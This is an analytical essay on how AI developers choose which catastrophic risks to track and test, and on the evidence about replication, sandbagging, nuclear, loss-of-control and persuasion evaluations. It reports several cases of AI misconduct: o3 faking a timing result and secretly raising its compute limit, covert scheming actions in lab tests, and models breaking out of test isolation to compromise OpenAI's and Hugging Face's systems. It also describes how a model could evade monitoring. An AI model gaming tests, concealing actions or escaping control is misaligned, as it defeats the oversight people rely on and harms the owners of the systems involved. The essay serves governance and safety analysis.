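next year's *v* = *v* + *aI* − *dv*

Here *I* is the year's investment in millions of dollars, *a* is the validity that each million buys, and *d* is the share of existing validity that the test loses in a year.

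Tests lose validity for several reasons. Models may improve until they all get nearly full marks, so their scores no longer distinguish them. Questions may leak into training data, so a model can remember the answers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, covers both problems along with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good when people make it a target.

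Suppose *a* is 0.05 and *d* is 0.25. The developer requires a validity of at least 0.5 before it tracks a risk. A tracked risk receives $4 million a year and an excluded one receives $0.5 million.

Validity settles where the yearly gain equals the yearly loss, at *v* = *aI*/*d*. For the tracked risk this is 0.05 × 4 / 0.25 = 0.8, which is above the bar of 0.5. For the excluded risk it is 0.05 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 0.1, so its test never reaches the bar and the risk never receives the $4 million that would get it there.

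The two risks could be equally dangerous and equally easy to test, differing only in that one was already on the list when the developer introduced the requirement.

A temporary grant can be enough to get the trapped risk tracked. If someone raises its funding to $4 million a year, validity rises from 0.1 to 0.275 after one year, 0.406 after two and 0.505 after three. The developer then starts tracking the risk, the $4 million a year becomes permanent, and validity keeps rising towards 0.8.

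If the grant ends after two years, validity stops at 0.406 and drifts back towards 0.1, and the $8 million buys no lasting change. Three years of funding is enough only if the developer adds the risk to its list soon after the grant ends. If the developer takes another year, validity falls to 0.404 and the risk no longer qualifies.

The model also applies to risks that a developer drops for another reason, such as doubt that the harm would be severe enough. When funding falls from $4 million to $0.5 million, validity falls from 0.8 to 0.625 in the first year and 0.494 in the second. If the developer later decides that the harm would be severe enough, the risk will now fail the measurability requirement.

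With these numbers, a test needs $2.5 million a year to keep its validity at 0.5. The trap therefore holds only if an excluded risk receives no more than $2.5 million a year from all sources together and a tracked risk receives more. If outside funders added $2.5 million every year to the excluded risk's $0.5 million, the validity of its test would settle at 0.6, and the test would pass the bar in the sixth year without any help from the developer.

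How quickly tests go out of date matters just as much. If they never did, even $0.5 million a year would eventually be enough, because each year's small gain would add to the last. Validity starting at 0.1 would reach the bar after 16 years, so the risk would be kept off the list for a long time but not permanently. If tests lost half their validity every year, $4 million a year would be too little. Validity would settle at 0.4, and a risk already on the list would fall off it.

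Returns on real investment would be less regular. The first million might add much more validity than the fourth, or a project might achieve nothing until it was large enough to run a proper trial. The formula would also take validity above 1 for a risk that receives more than $5 million a year, so it needs a cap. Tracking could also make tests lose validity faster, if developers started training their models with the tests in mind. If *d* rose above 0.4 for tracked risks, $4 million a year would no longer keep them above the bar.

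### Today's validity or achievable validity

So far, the developer has compared the validity of today's test with the bar. Suppose that it instead tracks the risk if the test would reach a validity of at least 0.5 with full funding.

The trapped risk then qualifies immediately. Its test has a validity of only 0.1, but $4 million a year would raise that to 0.8. The developer adds the risk to its list, pays for the work, and three years later has a test with a validity above 0.5. The trap disappears because the achievable validity depends on *a*, *d* and the size of a full budget, and none of these changes when a developer leaves a risk off its list.

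The table compares the two rules for a risk that starts outside the list with a validity of 0.1.

| Validity lost each year | With $0.5m a year | With $4m a year | If the bar applies to today's validity | If the bar applies to achievable validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reaches 0.5 after 16 years | Reaches 0.5 after 2 years | Excluded for 16 years | Tracked at once |
| 25% | Settles at 0.1 | Settles at 0.8 | Excluded permanently | Tracked at once |
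| 50% | Settles at 0.05 | Settles at 0.4 | Excluded permanently | Excluded permanently |

A risk whose tests lose half their validity each year stays off the list under both rules. But under the achievable-validity rule, its exclusion does not sustain itself, because the developer could fully fund work on the tests and still not get a good enough one. Anyone who thinks such a risk deserves tracking anyway would be objecting to having any minimum standard of validity.

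Whether the requirement sustains itself therefore depends on what "measurable" means. The strict reading applies the bar to the validity of today's tests, which can keep a risk excluded indefinitely. The practical reading applies it to the validity that reasonable effort could achieve, so a risk is not stuck outside the requirement because its tests are undeveloped. The loose reading would admit even the risk whose tests age fastest, because $6 million a year would bring their validity to 0.6. OpenAI seems to follow the practical reading, so the full argument probably does not describe the company's rule.

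A weaker version of the circle is still possible, because the practical reading relies on a developer's estimate, which may be wrong. Suppose the developer believes tests for a certain risk would lose 50% of their validity each year, when the true figure is 25%. It would expect full funding to achieve only 0.4 and would leave the risk out. With $0.5 million a year, the few people working on the risk might never collect enough evidence to correct the estimate.

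This would be easier to escape than the original trap. A pilot study or an outside expert might correct a bad estimate in months, whereas in the model, building the test takes three years of full funding. But people have to see an estimate to challenge it, and OpenAI does not publish one for any of its Research Categories.

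## Whether tracking a risk brings it evaluation work

If tracking a risk draws money and staff to testing it, tracked risks should have more and better tests than excluded risks that are about as dangerous, and testing for a risk should lag after a developer drops it from its list. If nobody outside the developers compensates for this, excluded risks should have hardly any tests. Researchers have counted tests by risk, which gives a rough check on both predictions. A closer check is to see how testing for particular risks has changed since April 2025, when OpenAI moved several off its list.

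### Counts of test questions

In *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), Prandi, Suriani and colleagues compared popular benchmarks with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code names thirteen capabilities (things a model can do) and nine propensities (ways it tends to behave) that matter for large-scale risks. The researchers searched public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google for the benchmarks the companies report. They excluded tests of pure coding and mathematics, kept five benchmarks and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six contain 194,955 questions in total.

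A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified every question by the capabilities and propensities it tests. Human experts labelled 597 of the questions to check the model's classifications. Agreement between the model and the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The table sets some of the results beside OpenAI's treatment of the nearest risk.

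| Ability in the EU Code | OpenAI's treatment since April 2025 | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber | Tracked | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological tracked, the others a Research Category | 17 |
| AI research and development | Tracked as AI self-improvement | 0 |
| Manipulation, persuasion and deception | Persuasion removed from the framework | 642 |
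| Autonomy | Research Category | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | Research Category | 0 |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | Replication a Research Category, self-improvement tracked | 0 |

These figures show no sign that tracking a risk brings it more evaluation work. The first three rows cover every risk OpenAI tracks and contain 48 questions, about one in every 4,000. Manipulation, which OpenAI does not track, has thirteen times as many.

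But these are mostly general exams, and developers don't use them to look for dangerous abilities. The researchers' list of commonly reported benchmarks includes one from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, that both OpenAI and Anthropic use, but it is not among the six. The researchers also left out the coding tests, which contain the questions closest to AI research, so a zero in that row is not surprising.

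The sorting was generous in other places. More than 100,000 questions count as tests of hallucination, a model's habit of stating falsehoods as fact. Most come from a collection of academic exam questions, and they count because a wrong answer to a factual question can be considered a hallucination. Prandi and colleagues treat hallucination and bias as components of harmful manipulation, which is how they get 88.2% coverage for that risk. Only 642 questions, a third of one percent, test manipulation itself. Most of the 813 questions on misalignment ask about ethical theories.

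None of the six benchmarks covers self-replication, but the paper's conclusion that "we have no established methods or early warning systems" for detecting it doesn't follow, because RepliBench had appeared earlier the same year.

Later work found tests in areas where *Bench-2-CoP* found none. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) assembles 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, which together cover all four of the Code's main risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It links each benchmark to particular harms, and those harms to the four risks. The selection shows that some public test exists for each risk. But because it includes only the benchmarks judged to give the clearest evidence, it can't show how public tests as a whole are distributed across the risks, and it doesn't establish whether the tests are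 any good.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) gives a more complete count. Its search of four research databases found 40 benchmarks, published between April 2023 and March 2026, that test how safely AI agents behave. Agent safety covers much more than OpenAI's Research Categories, since an agent can also do harm by obeying a malicious instruction. Still, 40 benchmarks in three years suggests that people study such behaviour even when no developer's framework requires it.

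Counting the tests in system cards, the reports developers publish with new models, would fit the question better, but the count would be biased the other way. OpenAI promises to disclose its evaluations only for Tracked Categories, so it could test an excluded risk thoroughly and publish nothing about it, and the risk would look neglected.

### Other reasons for a risk to have tests

Even a perfect count would not explain why some risks have more tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour. Only a minority include risks such as unlawful discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation. The risks that most frameworks concentrate on share several features that would attract tests even if no framework tracked them.

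The tracked risks are severe, so researchers would worry about them even without a framework. Governments worry about them too, and have officials to ask developers for evidence. Some of the tests also have commercial uses. A company that sells a coding assistant wants to know how well its models find flaws in software, whether or not it tracks cybersecurity as a risk. And some tests take little work to write. A biologist can write multiple-choice questions about viruses in an afternoon, whereas testing whether a model would resist being shut down requires a simulated workplace and someone to read through what the model did.

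Yu and colleagues sorted 210 benchmarks by whether people are aware of the risk being tested and whether anyone has studied how it arises. Most of the benchmarks cover risks that are both known and studied, and they use fixed triggers, such as a standard set of prompts known to break a model's rules. Test builders seem to choose risks that are easy to test and that they already know how to provoke, and developers may choose which risks to track in the same way.

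Hallucination and bias dominate the *Bench-2-CoP* questions although few frameworks track either, so a risk can attract tests without being tracked. Prandi and colleagues say this is because people noticed biased and false answers long before models could act autonomously. Customers also notice them, which gives companies a reason to pay for tests. That incentive is little help with rare catastrophes. A company hears about a false answer the same day, but it may never see a failed attempt at self-replication unless it looks for one.

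Listing a risk in a framework also doesn't guarantee evaluation work. One developer assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* includes loss of control in its framework, but published a threat model only for biological and chemical weapons. It described the exact scenarios for loss of control as "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". The assessors said the company still needed to model them, and gave it 50% on that criterion.

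There is better evidence that a threshold can lead to evaluation work once a model gets close to it. After warning in August 2026 that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI gathered more evidence, ran additional evaluations, and reached a conclusion within a month. The conclusion determined which safeguards OpenAI needed, so the company could not easily postpone the question. But cybersecurity also has all the other advantages, including commercial value and government attention, so it would be a mistake to expect the same effort for a risk just because OpenAI added it to its list.

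OpenAI's changes in April 2025 are a poor experiment because the company moved risks for reasons that could also affect how easy they are to test. But the changes do allow a comparison over time, and replication, sandbagging and nuclear weapons have had quite different histories since.

### Autonomous replication: a test without tracking

OpenAI's framework defines Autonomous Replication and Adaptation narrowly. To qualify, a model's survival, copying and illegal acts must together cause severe harm without using any ability that belongs to a Tracked Category. A model that spread by hacking would therefore fall under cybersecurity. This makes replication awkward to test on its own, because hacking is one of the more obvious ways for a model to get computers to run on.

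The UK government's AI Security Institute built a test anyway. RepliBench, from April 2025, divides replication into four parts: obtaining resources like money and computing power, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of a protected system, getting the copy to run on another computer, and keeping it running there. The institute wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and tried them on five models. With ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 families, and in 9 on the hardest versions. It could rent computers and write programs that spread themselves, but the models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that lasted. The institute concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of replicating yet.

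In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported that models' success rate on its replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%. It still doubted that models would replicate in real conditions.

That doubt is partly about validity, because a model that can do each part separately might fail to combine them while the owners of the computers try to stop it. To find out, testers would have to let a model attempt the whole task in a realistic setting, and the test would become more dangerous as the setting became more realistic. RepliBench is a useful warning system, but nobody has shown that a given score corresponds to a particular chance of escape.

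A public institute therefore supplied most of the evaluation work that should be missing if the measurability circle holds, in the same month that OpenAI stopped tracking the risk. The premise that nobody else will build the test looks wrong here. However, OpenAI did not resume tracking the risk. The company lists conversion to a Tracked Category as its potential response to progress on replication, but it gives no score or event that would trigger this. It also gave an immature threat model as its reason for the 2025 change, and if that is still the obstacle, a better test will not remove it.

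Several other developers did the opposite and added sections on autonomous replication and adaptation, misalignment and harmful manipulation to their frameworks during 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The dates show that the state of the science was compatible with either decision. They don't show whether RepliBench encouraged some of the additions, though it may have.

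### Sandbagging: tested because it spoils other tests

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, differs from most excluded risks because ignoring it casts doubt on a developer's results for tracked risks. As one would expect, it has attracted work from people who care only about biology or hacking.

Outside testers raised the problem at about the time OpenAI published version 2. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* describes two assessments of o3, a model released that month. METR tested it for three weeks and found that it cheated in roughly 1% to 2% of attempts. In one timed task, o3 replaced the function that measured time so that its program appeared very fast. When Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave o3 a limit of 100 units of computing power, the model raised the limit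 to 500 and concealed the change.

METR's percentage does not estimate how often o3 sandbagged, because cheating of this kind raises a score, whereas sandbagging lowers it. But a model that can tell how its test works can use that knowledge to do either. METR warned that conventional tests were no longer adequate for detecting a model that hides what it can do.

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their internal safety tests, which covered scheming, on each other's released models. Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim. A month later OpenAI published *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), written with Apollo. The researchers couldn't measure a secret aim, so they measured covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. Deliberately underperforming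 on a test is an action of this sort, though most covert actions don't involve tests of ability.

Researchers found covert actions in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They then trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

OpenAI acknowledges that the result may partly reflect models getting better at noticing tests rather than becoming more honest, and that some serious failures remained. This is a particularly bad problem for sandbagging, where the concern is that a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. Better tests, such as ones that look more like ordinary work, can reduce the uncertainty, but a model that still recognized them as tests would produce the same reassuring scores as an honest one.

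The work has continued. The outside assessors that OpenAI admitted in November 2026 are Apollo, METR and two research groups, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi quotes Apollo's plan, which gives a team of six people four months to examine four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during the company's internal use.
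- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

All of this work belongs to Undermining Safeguards or Sandbagging, so two untracked categories are now receiving some of the deepest outside access that OpenAI has granted. This is some evidence against the claim that investment follows tracking. However, the assessors work on OpenAI's terms, which supports the claim that outsiders cannot replace a developer's own work without the developer's help. According to Apollo's announcement, Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

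Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, she said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors may also ask to speak to people the company has not already approved.

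Sandbagging has not become a Tracked Category despite this work, and it probably never will. OpenAI plans only to correct its test results for it, which makes sense because sandbagging does harm by hiding something else. Whether the company actually corrects its biology and cyber scores matters more than whether sandbagging has its own category.

### Nuclear weapons: measurement behind closed doors

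Nuclear risk has the opposite problem. The threat is easy to understand and scores of experts know how to study it, but they work for governments and can't publish what they know. OpenAI named this secrecy as an obstacle in April 2025. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, after nuclear risk had been a Research Category for a year, OpenAI repeated the explanation in almost the same words and again promised to research the threat and consult national security officials.

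Since 2024, Anthropic has partly got around the secrecy by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US nuclear weapons stockpile. The agency tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, and has the classified knowledge to judge whether an answer would help someone build a weapon. It gives Anthropic only general measures and guidance, and Anthropic doesn't publish the results.

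In August 2025 the two announced a more visible piece of work, a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. That figure measures how well the classifier recognises dangerous conversations. A capability threshold would need a measure of how much the model itself could contribute to a bomb, which the accuracy figure doesn't provide.

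The agency's secret tests are closer to that, but it's unclear whether they meet OpenAI's criterion that a company must be able to "construct or adopt" an evaluation, since the developer isn't allowed to see the questions. If the agency was willing to test a developer's model and share its verdict, the developer could apply a threshold. But the developer couldn't examine the test's validity, and the public would have to trust both the developer and the agency.

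Anthropic's policy covered nuclear risk before the tests existed, grouping nuclear weapons with chemical and biological ones as most frameworks do. The developer that kept the risk on its list obtained the tests, which could mean that tracking a risk brings evaluation work. But with only two companies to compare, the US government's interest in nuclear weapons is at least as likely to explain the whole arrangement. The case is stronger evidence that Anthropic needed a partner with security clearances far more than it needed a bigger budget.

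OpenAI's governance framework again includes nuclear weapons in a formal risk category, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and has three tiers of danger. The second tier is about helping novices create known biological or chemical threats, and the third is about new biological agents and automated biological engineering. Neither mentions nuclear weapons, which shows that a risk can be included in a category without having a threshold of its own.

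### The exploratory tiers for loss of control

Most of the other Research Categories have also returned through the same document, under the heading of loss of control. OpenAI defines this as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and it includes autonomous conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Again there are three tiers:

| Tier | Ability to work alone | Ability to deceive |
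|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks with many steps, but below expert level | Deceives in narrow situations when heavily prompted, for example by doing slightly worse in a test when told to |
| 2 | Broadly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably avoids detection by a variety of test methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Hides so well that monitoring cannot rule out an escape from human control |

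The first tier includes sandbagging, the second includes sabotage of software, and the third includes a model's ability to gather resources while people try to stop it, which is much of what replication requires. OpenAI writes that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks. Before deployment, automated tests check whether models covered by the document have reached a new tier, and the company will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level.

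This is close to tracking. It falls short mainly because OpenAI calls the tiers "exploratory", except where they concern AI self-improvement, and says that they may change substantially. The tiers also come with no specific safeguards, unlike a High rating under the Preparedness Framework. It is also unclear where some models would belong. Each tier combines skill at work with skill at deception, and OpenAI does not say which tier a model reaches if it is in the third by one measure and the first by the other.

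When announcing the document, OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. So by late 2026 the same abilities have a different status under the company's own criteria than under a document it wrote for regulators. Better tests may have made the tiers easier to write, but the label "exploratory" gives little reason to think OpenAI was waiting for a validated evaluation.

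### The Hugging Face incident and the cost of not tracking

In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability, several of its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's own research systems and Hugging Face's. OpenAI says in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face and that it had reduced their safeguards to test the models fully. Branch (2026) says in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that the activity went unnoticed for days, and calls the incident a foreseeable failure of governance.

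OpenAI had foreseen something very like this. In the cybersecurity entry of its April 2025 framework, OpenAI warned that a model with strong hacking skills and Long-range Autonomy might bypass the barriers around it, which could compromise the company's ability to "track and mitigate all other risks". OpenAI tracked the hacking skills, but Long-range Autonomy was a Research Category, so no rule required the company to measure it in each new model.

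Tracking autonomy might have prevented the incident. The best argument for this is that OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had underestimated the model, as Constantin reported. Regular tests of how far each model could get without human direction might have corrected the estimate, and staff could then have built stronger barriers before they reduced the safeguards. The fifteen months between the warning and the incident were long enough to build at least a rough test.

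Making autonomy a Tracked Category might have added another score to a report without making the test environment any safer, unless OpenAI had also written stricter rules for autonomy. The models escaped during an evaluation for a risk that OpenAI did track, and an additional test of autonomy in the same weak enclosure could have gone wrong in the same way. The framework's rules also applied mostly to later stages, since a High rating in cybersecurity mainly requires safeguards before release and before large-scale internal use. OpenAI had already published its loss-of-control tiers two months earlier, and that did not prevent the escape either.

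It is fairer to say that OpenAI lost a chance to learn about the danger with less disruption. It has since suspended some training for two weeks and put more computing power into understanding how its systems reason and act, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI maintained that the changes were part of a wider tightening and not solely a response to the breach, so they can't be attributed entirely to it.

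By November, OpenAI was doing much of the testing that its Research Categories had never required. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the live internet, break through security boundaries and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. Previously, no release depended on work in a Research Category, which was a reason to expect that work to slip. The reviews partly address this problem without adding a Tracked Category.

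An alarming event therefore did more to advance autonomy testing in four months than putting autonomy on a research list had visibly done in fifteen. Waiting for such events is a poor way to allocate money, partly because developers can miss them. After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic said it had also found evidence that its models had broken into real systems during evaluations, Free Press Journal reports. If Anthropic looked only because a rival disclosed a breach, similar events elsewhere could have happened without anyone learning from them.

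## Persuasion and manipulation after their removal from tracking

Persuasion is the only risk that OpenAI has tracked and then dropped without keeping it as a Research Category. Researchers elsewhere have since tested AI persuasion on many thousands of people. This is surprising if excluding a risk from tracking reduces evaluation work on it, because persuasion should then have been neglected more than replication or nuclear weapons, on which OpenAI promised further research.

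### What OpenAI tracked in 2023

In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It was worried about cost as well as skill. Strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human work, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, whereas a model could produce anything up to its own level of skill for almost nothing. The company set four levels:

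| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | What OpenAI feared |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Very little, because such articles are already common |
| Medium | Like typical human writing, or a conversation with an ordinary person | Help for biased journalism, political campaigns and scams, as if someone had hired a large, cheap workforce |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
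| Critical | Enough to make almost anyone act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI's rule allowed it to release a model only if the model rated Medium or below with safeguards in place. A High rating for persuasion would therefore have blocked a release, just as a High rating for biological weapons would.

OpenAI included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) in this category. It also published results on persuasion, including a section in the GPT-4o system card, which *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* examines as a case study.

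The lower levels are much easier to test than the higher ones. To test for Medium, researchers can show some people a newspaper opinion piece and others a model's version, then compare how much each group's views change. The framework leaves the term "country-wide change agent" vague, and it is hard to see what experiment could test for one. A direct test for Critical would involve trying to persuade people to harm their own interests, which no ethics board should allow.

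OpenAI acknowledged that its thresholds were "speculative" and expected to refine them, but it still tracked persuasion. This counts against the premise that a developer needs a validated evaluation before it can track a risk.

### Why OpenAI dropped it

In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI gave two reasons for removing persuasion. It said that many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It also said that the framework covers risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

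OpenAI apparently stopped tracking persuasion because it doubted that the risk was severe enough, not because the risk was too hard to measure. Severity is the only criterion the company mentioned, although the word "criteria" leaves room for measurability. The absence of persuasion from the Research Categories also suggests that severity was the reason. OpenAI created those categories partly for risks that nobody can yet measure rigorously, but the risks must still have the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm. A risk that failed only on measurability would therefore have belonged there.

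That doubt depends heavily on how OpenAI measures harm, which is by deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A stolen election might not directly cause any of these on a large scale, although most people would consider it a grave harm to a country. Persuasion could therefore fail the criterion because these measures don't cover its main harms.

Persuasion could cause mass death. For example, a campaign that talked people out of taking a vaccine during an epidemic could kill thousands, though it would be hard to tell how many of them would have refused it anyway. OpenAI did not explain why this kind of threat model was not plausible or severe enough to track.

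Instead of tracking persuasion, OpenAI said it would rely on several other measures:

- Its rules for model behaviour and its usage policies prohibit using its products to manipulate political views, or for political campaigning and lobbying.
- It investigates misuse, including influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion.
- It continues to study how persuasive its models are and how they affect users' emotional well-being.
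- It supports technical standards and state laws on content provenance, meaning records of where a piece of media came from and whether AI made it.

These measures might stop some manipulation, but OpenAI dropped its commitment to assess each model for persuasion before release, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI could still run such a test, but a bad result would no longer hold up a release.

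### The objections

The blogger thezvi accepted that society has to deal with much of the problem, but thought this would not be enough at the higher levels. He argued that if a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, society could not be expected to cope, even with advance warning.

He also guessed that persuasion was excluded because the criteria require a harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, which was the only technical ground he could find among the five. Propaganda usually works slowly, and people can answer it. But he pointed out that persuasion might be impossible to undo, because its victims and others around them would have been convinced not to undo it, and that a sufficiently persuasive model could convince people that it was not very persuasive.

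This is a good objection to assuming that persuasion is always reversible, but it depends on a model far more persuasive than any that existed in 2025, and it does not show that such a model is likely. Still, if developers should track risks early, as thezvi argues, the absence of such a model is a poor reason to stop tracking persuasion.

Critics quoted by Goldman and Kahn worried about more ordinary harms. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several policy institutes, said the decision ignored context and that persuasion may be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks less priority just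 as AI systems were "inching up" on those risks.

An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the change, partly on grounds of measurability. He thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service, and said the risk was more amorphous than weapons or hacking and difficult to evaluate before release.

### Google sets a threshold

In April 2025, thezvi complained that other developers' frameworks also lacked a persuasion category. Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework.

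A model reaches Google's manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that a Google representative said the company was tracking this ability and had developed new evaluations with human participants. That November, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) included manipulation as one of the four main risk domains.

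The threshold is still in force in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), the latest that Google DeepMind lists. Google labels it "exploratory", describes the research as nascent and warns that the threshold may change substantially. The same version introduced a lower level of concern for some other risks, to cover harms that are significant but not severe. It added no such level for manipulation.

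If a model reached the threshold, Google would still have to develop safeguards, write a safety case and get internal approval before a full external release. Google also recommends protecting such a model against theft to the same standard as one that reaches its thresholds for weapons or cyberattacks.

In explaining that recommendation, Google notes that harm from manipulation develops more slowly and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. These points resemble OpenAI's arguments for leaving persuasion to society, as well as the reason thezvi suspected for that decision, reversibility. Google treats them as reasons against even costlier security, but keeps the risk on its list.

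Like Google, xAI assesses harmful manipulation, together with weapons and cybersecurity, according to its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Developers looked at the same immature science and made opposite decisions, so the state of the science can't have determined either decision.

### What Google's evaluation measures

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind Google's tests of Gemini 3 Pro. It distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people facts and reasons they can examine. Manipulation gets around their ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

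The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. About a third of them read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of steering them in a particular direction. In one version the researchers told it to use manipulative techniques, and in the other they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive.

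Afterwards the researchers checked whether participants had changed their beliefs and whether they would act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The funds and supplements were invented, and all participants learned this at the end.

On public policy, both versions of the model strengthened people's existing beliefs more often than the cards did, and made people more willing to sign a petition. In finance, both also made people more willing to put money into their chosen strategy. The health results were weaker, and the version without instructions to manipulate strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries, so a developer could not safely assume that a result from one place holds everywhere.

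The researchers also measured how often the model tried to manipulate. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its responses contained a manipulative technique when the researchers had asked for one, compared with 8.8% when they had not. The most common techniques included appeals to fear and guilt. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how well they changed people's minds about policy. A developer can automate the counting of manipulative phrases at low cost, but on this evidence the count is a poor guide to whether the model changes people's minds.

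Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that they could not ethically cause significant harm to their participants. They measured small changes as an indicator of a larger risk. Those changes may come from honest persuasion as well as manipulation. The comparison with cards does not show whether the model was better than a human.

The study is some evidence that tracking a risk goes together with evaluating it, but it is hard to say which caused which, because members of the team had already published a taxonomy of AI manipulation in 2024, a year before Google set its threshold. Their research may have led to the threshold, or Google's concern may have led to both.

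### AI against debating champions

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a British team (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI with people who persuade others for a living or for sport. The UK's AI Security Institute supported the work. Across four preregistered experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations.

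In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it. Participants were not told which they were talking to. They rated the proposal again after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

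The researchers chose skilled human persuaders and gave them incentives to do well. They ran a tournament with 1,154 entrants to find good amateurs. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. The best persuaders could win £1,000. The professional canvassers, who had a median experience of around 10,000 conversations, received £140 an hour.

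| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how persuasive each of their conversations had been, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

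Speed seems to explain most of the gap. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write replies of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of humans and AIs, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants mostly could not tell when a persuader was making things up.

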